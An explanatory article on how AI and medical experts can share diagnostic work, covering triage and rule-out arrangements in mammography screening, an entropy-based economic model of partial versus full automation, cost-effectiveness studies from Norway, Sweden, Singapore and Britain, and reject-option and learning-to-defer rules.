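# Dividing Work Between AI and Experts: Partial and Full Automation in Triage and Diagnosis

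## How AI and experts can share a stream of cases

Much expert work involves making similar judgments repeatedly. A radiologist checks one mammogram after another for cancer, and a dermatologist chooses among dozens of possible diagnoses for each patch of skin. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can make many of these judgments too, so an organisation that installs it has to decide which ones to give to the software. The software might handle every case from start to finish. Alternatively, in a coarse-to-fine workflow, it might sort cases by risk or difficulty (triage) or narrow a long list of possible answers to a short one, leaving the finer decision to an expert.

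Breast screening makes a good first example because nearly every image is normal. Norway's national programme, BreastScreen Norway, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, and in 2024 it carried out about 247,000 examinations. Two radiologists read each one independently, which is called double reading and is usual in European screening. Each reader scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either reader gives a 2 or more, radiologists discuss the examination at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% ended in a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists therefore made nearly half a million readings to find fewer than 1,600 cancers.

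Suppose software scores every examination before a radiologist opens it. The score has no effect until the service attaches a rule to it, and different rules have very different results. If low-scoring examinations go to one reader instead of two, the half-million readings can fall by almost half. If they go to no reader, more than half of the women may get a result without anyone looking at their images.

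Norway's double reading without software involves no automation, because people do the whole task. Under full automation, the AI does the whole task for every case, and no expert decides on individual cases. Under partial automation, the AI does part of the task, or all of it for some cases, and people do the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as points on a continuum and uses it to build an economic model of how far a firm should automate. Partial automation ranges from software that only changes the order of a reading list to software that settles nine in ten cases by itself, so a designer who chooses it still has to decide how much of the work the AI will do.

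### Scores, thresholds and errors

Comparing the options requires a few measures of accuracy, and Norwegian data provide real counts for them. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial system, Transpara, on 99,489 past examinations from two Norwegian centres. It scored each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. The researchers already knew the outcomes. Radiologists had found 688 cancers at screening, and doctors had diagnosed another 195, called interval cancers, between two screening rounds after a screen that had not detected them.

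A threshold is the score at which a case changes from one route to another. With the threshold at 10, the counts are these:

| AI score | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (flagged) | 704 | 9,702 | 10,406 |
| 1 to 9 (not flagged) | 179 | 88,904 | 89,083 |
| All | 883 | 98,606 | 99,489 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software correctly flags, here 704 of 883, or 79.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, here 88,904 of 98,606, or 90.2%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here below 0.9%. Sensitivity rises to 89.7% at the same threshold when only the 688 cancers that radiologists had found are counted, because this leaves out interval cancers, which are much harder to see or may not have been visible at all at screening.

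Lowering the threshold misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. If the service flags every score of 8 or higher, sensitivity rises to 90.4% and specificity drops to 71.4%, with 29,042 examinations flagged instead of 10,406. The right threshold depends on what happens after an examination is flagged. Sending every examination with a score of 10 to a second reader does little harm, but recalling all those women directly would, according to *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, push the recall rate to around 10%, two to four times the programme's normal rate.

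The chance that a flagged case is cancer depends partly on prevalence, which is a property of the patient group and not of the software. Only 6.8% of the flagged examinations in the table were cancer, although the software ranked most of the cancers correctly. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 47% of flags would be right in a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer. The share of unflagged cases with cancer would also rise, from 0.2% to about 2.4%. A threshold that looks safe in screening can therefore be a poor one for women who come in with a lump.

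The table also shows that Transpara's scores rank examinations but are not probabilities. With calibrated probabilities, one in ten of all cases scored 10% would have the condition. On Transpara's scale, an examination scored 9 had a 0.5% chance of being cancer, and one scored 10 had a chance about thirteen times higher. Anyone setting a threshold on such a scale needs local data to know what risk each score represents.

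### Four arrangements, and who can catch a miss

The software misses the 179 cancers below the threshold. What happens to them depends on which of four arrangements the service uses. People often call all four "AI triage".

In the mildest arrangement, the AI only reorders the queue. Experts read every case as before, but the flagged ones come first. This suits emergencies such as stroke, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate device class for it, which dates from its 2018 decision on ContaCT, a stroke product from Viz.ai. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It is also the most common type. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) counted 104 FDA-cleared products that help clinicians interpret medical images,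 and 59% of them were triage devices.

An expert will see the miss here, only later. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, model the reading list as a line with priority classes, in which flagged cases go ahead of unflagged ones. The share of cases in the fast lane is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

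With the Norwegian figures, the first term is 0.7% and the second is 9.8%, so most of the people moved up the queue are healthy. A patient whose bleed the software missed waits behind all of them, longer than without the software. In routine screening, a day's delay rarely matters, so reordering would change almost nothing for the 179 cancers, which two radiologists would still review.

The AI can also decide how many experts read a case. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, software sent each examination to single or double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to Live Science's *A second set of eyes*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. If Norway's 2024 examinations had the same spread of scores as the 99,489 in the table,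 this rule would cut the readings from about 494,000 to 273,000. A radiologist would still read each of the 179 misses and could catch it, but the service would lose the second radiologist, who might have seen what the first overlooked. Hovda and colleagues consider a simpler rule, in which software replaces one of the two readers for every examination, whatever its score.

When the AI closes a case, its decision is final and no expert reads the case. The rest are forwarded cases, which go to an expert. In radiology this is called "rule-out". *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a service can avoid many readings while missing few cancers. But no expert can catch those misses at the time. They come to light later, when the woman notices a symptom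 or attends her next screen, or when someone checks a sample of the closed cases.

Bergan and colleagues consider a hypothetical rule that closes only examinations scored 1 to 5, which is more cautious than closing every examination scored below 10. The rule removes 55,150 of the 99,489 examinations from the reading list, along with 59 cancers. Radiologists had found 15 of these cancers at screening and missed the other 44. Whether to count all 59 against the software or only the 15 is an open question. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish a gross rate, which counts all cancers among the closed cases, from a net rate, which counts only those a radiologist would have caught.

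An AI can label a case as normal without closing it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists still read them. The radiologists sent 8,032 of these to consensus and confirmed 20 cancers. If the tag had closed the cases, the same software, with the same accuracy, would have left those 20 women with a normal result. When the AI closes every case, the arrangement is full automation. McNamara and colleagues found that as of October 2023 the FDA had cleared image interpretation without clinician review for only one application, in diabetic eye disease.

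In the remaining arrangement, the expert sees every case, but the AI first narrows the possible answers. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) formalizes this approach. For a case with features x, the system selects a subset C(x) of the L possible labels, and the expert must choose from that subset. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls the subset's size. At λ = 1 the subset contains every label, so the expert's options are unchanged. At λ = 0 it contains only the AI's top choice, which the expert has to accept.

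If the shortlist omits the true diagnosis, the expert can correct the mistake only if allowed to choose outside the list. Otherwise the answer will be wrong however good the expert is, and the expert may well know it is wrong. Designers can lift the restriction, but good results then depend on experts recognizing when to trust the list, which is the reason *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives for keeping it.

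### Assistance and role separation

All four arrangements differ from assistance, in which the expert and the AI judge the same case together. In assistance, the radiologist sees the whole image and can give any answer, while the software marks suspicious spots or suggests a diagnosis. The expert can in principle overrule any error. The difficulty is that the expert sees the AI's opinion while forming their own. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI help sometimes defer to it too much, which is automation bias, and sometimes discount valid findings, which is automation neglect. Real services mix the two approaches. In MASAI, the software chose the number of readers and also highlighted suspicious findings for them, so even a radiologist who read a low-scoring image alone had help from the AI.

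In July 2025 Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* for moving away from assistance towards "role separation". RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a release from the society that publishes the journal, sets out their three models:

- AI first: the software does the opening stretch of the work, for example by assembling the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
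- Doctor first: the radiologist begins, and the software follows with tasks such as drafting the report or recommending follow-up.
- Case allocation: some cases go entirely to the AI, some entirely to a radiologist, and the rest to a combination of the two.

Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that the pair favoured case allocation, which they split into ruling out normal cases, allocating readers by risk, and routing by complexity. Closing cases is plainly a form of ruling out normal cases, and MASAI's rule allocates readers by risk. A shortlist fits best under "AI first". Reordering the queue has no obvious place in the framework because everyone still reads the same cases, so it doesn't separate roles.

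The three models define who acts when, which helps in planning a department's day, and the authors expect hospitals to switch between them. The models do not establish whether an error can still be caught. Under doctor first, a radiologist can correct a bad draft report because the images are fresh in mind. Under AI first, the radiologist may not notice that a summary leaves out an earlier cancer, because few people check for omissions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* records a tighter combination that Rajpurkar has since proposed, in which the AI reads the cases on which it is confident, clinicians read the others, and clinicians see the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

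Engineers developed scales for dividing work between people and computers long before AI could read mammograms. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) graded the automation of remote-controlled underwater vehicles in ten levels, from an operator who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. They also distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. An AI that assists an expert on a case is sharing control, while an AI that closes the case itself has been handed the task. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a system can be automated to different levels for different functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action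 and carrying it out. At one of the lower levels of their scale, the computer narrows the options to a few, as an AI does when it gives an expert a shortlist.

These scales assign a level of automation to a function, but a service that routes cases by score also needs to distinguish between cases. A single level for the whole service would average over examinations that are handled very differently. For example, if the service closes mammograms scored 1 to 5 without a human reading and double-reads the rest, a mammogram scored 3 is near the top of the scale and one scored 8 is near the bottom.

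## Deciding how much of a task to automate

Li and colleagues treat the choice of how much of a task to automate as a question of cost. More accurate software saves more expert time, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest option may be no automation, partial automation or full automation. In radiology, their running example, they describe partial automation as a coarse-to-fine workflow.

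### Measuring how much deciding is left

To compare savings with costs, the model needs a measure of how much work the software has done when it has only narrowed the answer. Li and colleagues take one from information theory. The entropy of a task is the uncertainty a person faces before looking at the case:

H_task = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over all of them. If a scan could show any of eight equally likely findings, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. With two equally likely findings, it is ln 2, or 0.69. Each halving of the list reduces the entropy by the same amount, so going from eight findings to four counts as the same amount of work as going from two to one.

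Real software usually gives every finding a probability rather than leaving a definite list of candidates, and some of those probabilities are wrong. Cross-entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after the software has given its answer. It is the average of −ln q over all cases, where q is the probability the software gave to the true finding. Software that always gives the true finding 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as a choice between two equally likely findings. If it always gives the true finding 99%, the cross-entropy is 0.01. Confident mistakes raise the average heavily, since a case in which the true finding got only 1% contributes 4.6.

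Experts make mistakes too, so nobody has to remove all the uncertainty. Li and colleagues set the target, H_req, at the cross-entropy that matches the accuracy people usually reach on the task. They then assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty that person has to remove. Without AI this is H_task − H_req. With AI it is H_AI − H_req, where H_AI is the software's cross-entropy. The share of time saved, called the labour substitution ratio, is

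r = min((H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), 1)

Suppose the software cuts the eight findings to two equally plausible ones and the target is 0.1, meaning the finished diagnosis puts roughly 90% probability on the right finding. Then r = (2.08 − 0.69) / (2.08 − 0.10), or about 0.70. Because r is capped at 1, software that is better than the experts does not score higher, since there is no more labour to save.

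The ratio applies only to the part of the task that the software could do in principle. Li and colleagues call this share δ. If the staff cost of doing everything by hand is wτY (the wage, times the time per decision, times the number of decisions), the cost with AI is

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × wτY + κ

where κ is the cost of building and running the software. If half of the task is automatable, a ratio of 0.70 leaves 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 = 0.65 of the original labour. A shortlist that removes six of eight findings therefore saves about 35% of staff time, and even perfect software would save only 50%.

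### What accuracy costs

AI models improve predictably as developers give them more training data, more training steps and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but the gains shrink. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. To estimate one for image classification, Li and colleagues took a vision model called Swin Transformer, trained it on 500 categories from the ImageNet photograph collection, and then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on narrower tasks. They varied the number of classes, the amount of data and the size of the model in 80 combinations, and fitted this formula to the results:

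H_AI = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

D is the number of training images, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are constants, and all of them except G depend on how many classes the software must tell apart. Adding images shrinks only the first fraction, so a developer who wants high accuracy has to increase all three inputs together.

The formula gives the labour substitution ratio for a smaller and a larger system. A ratio of 100% would require perfect answers. The larger system has 4 times the images, 5 times the training steps and 20 times the parameters. Its computing cost for training is 100 times as high, because that cost grows with steps times parameters.

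| Possible answers | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 35.1% | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 63.6% |

A hundredfold increase in training computation saves another 40 percentage points of human time when there are 500 possible answers, but only another 11 for a yes-or-no question. Savings rise slightly between 2 and 10 answers because people take longer to choose among ten, which leaves more time to save, and the software is still nearly as accurate. Beyond 10, the software's falling accuracy matters more than the extra time people need.

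### None, some or all

In this model every unit of uncertainty that the software removes is worth the same amount of staff time, while the price of removing the next unit keeps rising. A firm should go on improving its software for as long as the next unit costs less than the labour it saves. That rule has three possible outcomes:

- Full automation, if the next improvement is still worth its price all the way to the required accuracy.
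- Partial automation, if the price overtakes the saving before that point. The firm stops there and people finish the work.
- No automation, if the total cost exceeds the total saving at every level of accuracy.

The last outcome is common because of fixed costs. Li and colleagues estimate that a system costs $2.14 million to develop and $295,000 a year to maintain, or $3.49 million over a five-year life, discounted at 5%. If a radiology group spends $2 million a year on the task in the example above, a 35% saving is worth about $3.2 million over five years at the same discount rate, so the group would lose money even if data and computing were free. A group that spends $3 million a year would save $4.8 million, which could exceed its total costs for the system.

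Software that gives the larger group a finished answer instead of a list of two would save it another $450,000 a year, or about $2 million over the system's life. If the extra accuracy costs more than that, the group is better off keeping the shortlist. But if ten such groups share one system, the improvement is worth about $20 million to them together, and the cost of training the system barely changes. Adding users can therefore make full automation the best choice instead of partial automation, even when the task and technology stay the same.

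Li and colleagues use "full automation" for any case where r = 1, meaning that the software does all of the automatable part. When δ is below 1, people still do the rest, so the paper's results on "full automation" can apply to jobs that are only partly automated.

### What the model gives for the US economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They asked 3,778 survey respondents how often workers make mistakes at these tasks and how often a blindfolded worker would. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, estimated how many separate visual decisions each task involves, how many classes each decision has, and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers checked its answers.

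If every firm had to build its own software, only 10.8% of the automatable work in these tasks, measured by pay, would be worth automating, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If the firms in each narrowly defined industry shared a system, the share of work worth automating would rise to 96.7%. With a single system for the whole economy, it would be 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation. Even then, the automated work would account for less than 4% of all US pay, since most work is not visual.

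The complexity of a task affects how much of it is worth automating. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with few classes, such as checking a bag for tampering, and nearly all of this work is worth automating fully if the industry shares a system. Zoologists spend 13% of their time identifying and counting species, which involves more than 250 classes. Less than half of that work is worth automating, and only partially.

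These percentages are less reliable than they look. The survey respondents, whom Li and colleagues call domain experts, were members of the online panel Prolific who said they knew the occupation, and some tasks have as few as five answers. The engineering cost comes from a single IBM project that built a system for forecasting time series, not for analyzing images. The jump between separate and shared systems is so large that moderate errors in these inputs would probably not remove it, but the exact split between partial and full automation is less certain.

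### Where the assumptions fail in diagnosis

The assumption that more uncertain decisions take longer comes from psychology experiments by Hick and Hyman in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of their choice. But a linear relation can still start above zero. A radiologist has to open the examination, search the image and record a result even when the answer is nearly certain.

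Screening shows how badly entropy can understate the work a decision takes. In Norway, 0.63% of screening examinations lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a reader who always answered "no cancer" without looking at the images would be right more than 99% of the time. The entropy of that decision is 0.038 nats, about one eighteenth of the entropy of an even choice between two options. But readers don't read a screening mammogram eighteen times faster than a scan with even odds of disease, because most of the work is looking for something that is usually absent.

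If a third of the automatable reading time is fixed in this way, the two-item shortlist saves 23% of total labour instead of 35%, because the expert still opens every case. Software that closes cases also removes the fixed time on those cases. Two systems with the same r can therefore save very different amounts of time, so a designer should time real readings before relying on the ratio.

Li and colleagues also assume that AI and human work are perfect substitutes, so that the expert starts exactly where the software stopped. But an expert who distrusts the list and considers all eight findings again saves no time, regardless of the formula's result, while one who trusts it too much saves time but passes on its errors. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found that it is usually best to assign a case to either a person or the AI, rather than to a person with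 AI help.

The formula fails for a strict shortlist, which gives every excluded finding a probability of zero. If the list omits the true finding in even one case in a thousand, that case contributes −ln 0, which is infinite, so the average is infinite too, however good the other 999 lists were. Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring H_AI to be no greater than H_task, although shortlists are one of their own examples of partial automation.

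A designer can get a usable number by leaving a little probability on the excluded findings. If the list of two contains the correct finding in 95% of cases, and the software spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other six, cross-entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.95, r falls from 0.70 to 0.57, and the total labour saving falls from 35% to 29%. The 29% figure is valid only if the expert may choose a finding outside the list. Otherwise, extra time cannot recover the 5% of cases in which the list omits the correct finding. Those cases alone contribute 0.24 to the cross-entropy, more than twice the 0.1 that the task allows, so the workflow cannot meet the target.

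The model also simplifies by measuring accuracy with a single number, even though a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines this trade-off in screening for diabetic eye disease. Higher sensitivity finds more patients at risk but may raise medical costs, while higher specificity avoids needless referrals but may miss more cases. The most accurate system is therefore not necessarily the best value.

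The other simplification is to cap the software's quality at human level. Li and colleagues argue that accuracy gets expensive so quickly that software as good as people will nearly always become worth building before software that is better. That may correctly predict when automation arrives, but the cap leaves out too much to be a good basis for choosing between designs in medicine, because better detection can be worth far more than the reading time saved.

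*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) simulates the costs of breast screening for 1,000 women who attend from age 40 to 74. In the AI programme, two radiologists read the 30% of examinations with the highest AI scores and one radiologist reads the rest. This avoids 11,810 readings and saves €20,703, slightly less than the €20,840 cost of the AI licence. The saving is small because a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations in that time, or about €2.70 per reading.

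The programme is still €59,320 cheaper. All of the saving comes from cancer treatment, because in the model the AI programme finds more cancers early. Li's equation would show no gain here. But the Swedish result also depends on an assumption by Lyth and colleagues that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer. If some of them would never have caused symptoms, the saving is smaller.

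### Cost studies that compare partial with full automation

Studies of whole screening programmes can count these later costs. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), an early study from Singapore, compared human graders with two AI systems for checking photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It used the actual costs of screening 39,006 patients in 2015 and simulated the two AI options. Screening cost US$77 per patient per year with human graders, $66 with a fully automated system, and $62 with a semi-automated system in which software filtered the images before a human assessed them.

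Removing the remaining people would cost more because the software alone wrongly refers more healthy patients, and their extra appointments cost more than the graders' time. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of such studies, gives the accuracy figures. Sensitivity was 89.9% in all three arrangements. Specificity was 99.2% for human graders and 99.6% for the semi-automated system, but only 81.8% for the software alone. Out of 1,000 healthy patients, full automation would wrongly refer 182, compared with 8 for human graders and 4 for the semi-automated system.

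The result therefore depended on the specificity of one automated system. According to another review, *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*, this affected the cost difference more than any other input. The difference was only $4, so somewhat better software could have reversed the ranking. The study is good evidence that a human check on flagged cases can pay for itself, but it doesn't show whether one would today.

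Two 2026 studies of breast screening examined the same question and reached different conclusions. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 women over 50 years. The last column compares each option with double reading, in Singapore dollars (SGD).

| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False positives | Change in total cost |
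|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 69.1% | 95.4% | 144 | 1,761 | none |
| One radiologist and AI | 71.5% | 96.8% | 131 | 1,225 | −SGD 316,000 |
| AI alone | 80.5% | 89.3% | 85 | 4,097 | +SGD 1.35 million |

AI alone makes each scan SGD 30 cheaper. The false-positive counts imply about 38,000 scans, so this saves roughly SGD 1.1 million before discounting. Total costs still rise, and as in the retinal study, the AI's specificity affects the result most. With a higher threshold, the AI would produce fewer false positives but miss some of the extra cancers it now finds.

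Full automation is arguably better value than partial automation on the figures reported by Goh and colleagues, although they call the combination of radiologist and AI the most cost-effective option. The combination costs less, but it gains 15.9 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), compared with about 72 for AI alone. One QALY is a year in full health. Moving from the combination to AI alone costs around SGD 30,000 per extra QALY, which is below the SGD 50,000 that the researchers treat as acceptable in Singapore.

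Full automation was the cheapest option for Britain's National Health Service screening programme, which Hill and Roadevin (2026) modelled in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* using accuracy data from ScreenTrustCAD, a large Swedish trial. Replacing one of the two human readers with AI saved £31 per woman invited over her lifetime, and replacing both saved £160, while adding AI to the two readers raised costs by £73. The main reason is that each human reading costs £25.11 by Hill and Roadevin's estimate, while the AI costs £5.91 per examination, including local computing and oversight. For Sweden, Lyth and colleagues count only the radiologist's time, which puts the cost of a reading at about a tenth of the British figure, so removing one saves correspondingly less.

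Hill and Roadevin give AI-only reading a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option because of the money it saves. Its effect on health is uncertain, with estimates ranging from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094. But at the British value of £20,000 per QALY, even the largest loss in that range is worth only about £15, far less than the £160 saved.

It is harder to choose between the two AI options on cost alone. Among 100,000 simulated women, 1,535 die of breast cancer with AI-only reading, 1,506 with one human reader and AI, and 1,545 with two human readers. Compared with AI-only reading, keeping one reader avoids 29 deaths and costs about £12.8 million more, or roughly £440,000 per death avoided. The usual rules of health economics favour saving the money, but a screening programme that has to explain the choice to the women it invites may well decide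 to keep the reader. The model also leaves out how women would respond to a screen that no person reads. If fewer attended, some of the benefit would be lost.

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, by Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, uses another cost model to compare several ways to divide mammography between experts and AI. The Illinois News Bureau, which belongs to Ahsen's university, reports that they concluded AI's value comes from strategic task-sharing, not from replacing people.

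These studies disagree about full automation because the cost of human reading, the cost of follow-up tests and the rate of false alarms vary between countries and products. Full automation looks better where human reading is expensive, follow-up tests are cheap and the software raises few false alarms. A service can measure all three factors before deciding how much to automate.

### Whether partial automation will last

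Li and colleagues describe partial automation as "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome", and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results fit this description for separate firms, where partial automation makes up nearly four fifths of what is worth automating, but not for shared systems. With one system for the whole economy, partial automation accounts for 3.8 points out of 99.6. When a shared industry system leaves some of the visual work to people, it still automates an average of 93.4% of that work.

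Hospitals are already much closer to the shared case, because they seldom build diagnostic software and instead buy a product that many others use. The studies above put the price at SGD 5 per scan in Singapore, about €1.90 in Sweden and £2.02 in Britain, compared with $3.49 million for each site. Each hospital still has to pay for its own local computing, governance and staff time for oversight, which account for £3.89 of the £5.91 per examination in the British model. Li and colleagues also describe their economy-wide figure as an upper bound, because reaching it would require the same system to work equally well everywhere.

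Cheaper and more capable models also favor more automation. Li and colleagues assume that computing prices fall by a factor of 1.22 each year. The largest model in their experiments had 88 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A footnote explains that they left out much larger models partly because these would "trivially achieve full automation" at reasonable levels of complexity. They also acknowledge that a general model is already accurate enough for some tasks without further training. For those tasks, models are already past the steep part of the cost curve, on which the case for partial automation rests.

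Their argument is strongest for tasks with hundreds of possible answers and few users, such as the zoologists' identification of species or, in medicine, the diagnosis of rare diseases. For other tasks, the cost of accuracy is a weak reason to expect people to keep part of the automatable work. Two other reasons for keeping people involved do not depend on that cost. First, the software cannot do some of the work, so a share of 1 − δ remains even at r = 1. Second, having a person check flagged cases may cost less than the false alarms this prevents, as in the Singapore retinal study.

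A service that keeps human readers because its software raises too many false alarms should compare the costs again whenever it changes the software, the threshold or the price it pays for a reading, since its reason for keeping them may no longer hold.

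## Choosing which cases the AI closes and what the expert sees

A service that lets the AI close some cases needs a rule for choosing them. The standard rule weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of passing the case to someone else. C. K. Chow worked it out for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Engineers call the ability to hand off a case the reject option.

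Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and passing the case to a person has a loss of c. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected loss is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when p is above 1 − c and otherwise pass the case on. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this rule gives two thresholds, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out. With c = 0.2, the machine answers "healthy" when the risk of disease is below 20% and "diseased" when it is above 80%, and a person takes the cases in between. At c = 0.5 the middle band disappears, because the more likely of the two answers never has an expected loss above 0.5.

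### When closing a case costs less than reading it

This version treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in screening a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary recall. Passing a case on doesn't guarantee a right answer either, since experts miss cancers too. To allow for both, let p be the patient's risk of disease, M the cost of a miss, s the expert's sensitivity and R the cost of a reading. If the AI closes the case as normal, the expected cost is pM. If it forwards the case, the service pays R, and the expert still misses the disease with probability 1 − s, so the expected cost is R + p(1 − s)M. Closing is cheaper when

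p × M × s < R

If a miss costs €20,000, the expert finds 85% of cancers and a reading costs €5, the risk threshold is 5 / (20,000 × 0.85), or about 3 in 10,000. Below that risk, a reading costs more than it is expected to save.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 1.6 in 10,000 at the Swedish cost of about €2.70 per reading and rises to about 15 in 10,000 at a cost of 25, close to the British estimate, so the same examination might be worth reading in Sweden but not in Britain. The cost of a miss is harder to estimate than that of a reading. It should include only the harm done by the delay, because doctors eventually diagnose most missed cancers.

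The formula also leaves out the expert's false alarms. If readers recall 3% of healthy women and each recall costs €100, forwarding a case costs another €3, and the threshold rises from 3 to nearly 5 in 10,000.

In screening, the AI can close cases only as normal, because a high score isn't enough to start treatment. Even among the Norwegian cases with the highest AI score, only 6.8% were cancer.

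The threshold applies to the riskiest case that the AI closes, because a group with a low average risk can include cases with a much higher risk. Suppose the AI closes 40,000 examinations with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and another 10,000 with a risk of 8 in 10,000. The average of 2.4 in 10,000 looks safe, but the service should forward the second group, because reading it would cost €50,000 and find about seven cancers, worth €136,000 at the assumed values. The AI can still close the first group, because reading it would cost €200,000 and find three or four cancers, worth €68,000.

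The value of s should be the expert's sensitivity on the cases in question, which can be far from the overall figure. The cautious Norwegian rule of closing scores 1 to 5 would remove 55,150 examinations containing 59 cancers, or 11 in 10,000. That rate is well above the threshold if readers find 85% of the cancers, but two radiologists had found only 15 of the 59, or 25%. Reading these examinations therefore brought a benefit of about €5.40 per examination, at a cost of €10 for two readings. They are worth closing on average, but a service would need separate counts for each score to tell whether the examinations scored 5 are.

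Those counts have to be large. In 10,000 examinations with a true risk of 3 in 10,000, chance alone will usually produce between one and six cancers. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities contain significant errors. The service only needs to know which side of the threshold each case is on, not its exact probability, so it can concentrate its data collection on scores near the threshold.

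### Who is more likely to be right

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the AI passes on, as if the expert were equally good at all of them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces this fixed penalty with the expert's chance of being wrong on each case. Under the new rule, the AI forwards a case when the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it.

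Comparing the AI's confidence with the expert's likely accuracy can reverse a decision based on the AI's confidence alone. Suppose the AI is 70% confident about a blurred scan of a kind that experts get right 60% of the time. The AI should keep the scan, even though 70% sounds low. If the AI is 95% confident about a scan that experts get right 99% of the time, it should forward the scan, unless the four-point gain in accuracy doesn't justify the expert's time. The expert may also have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history.

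One way to apply the rule is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the diagnostic model is too simple to learn every kind of case. Their example has two groups of patients, and experts classify the larger group perfectly. A diagnostic model trained separately is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. Fitting it only to the smaller group would work better, because the experts can handle the larger one.

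Their solution is to train both parts together. The model chooses among the usual diagnoses plus one extra answer, "defer", and gives each a probability q. For a training case with true diagnosis y, the penalty is

−log q(y) − [1 if the expert was right, 0 if not] × log q(defer)

When the expert was wrong on a training case, only the first term counts, so the model can lower its penalty only by learning the diagnosis. When the expert was right, the model can also lower it by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty leads to the rule above. The method needs a record of what experts decided on the training cases, which many medical datasets lack.

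How a system estimates uncertainty also affects how much work it forwards. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added uncertainty estimates to a deferral system for chest X-rays. When they used it to detect fluid around the lungs, it forwarded 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right).

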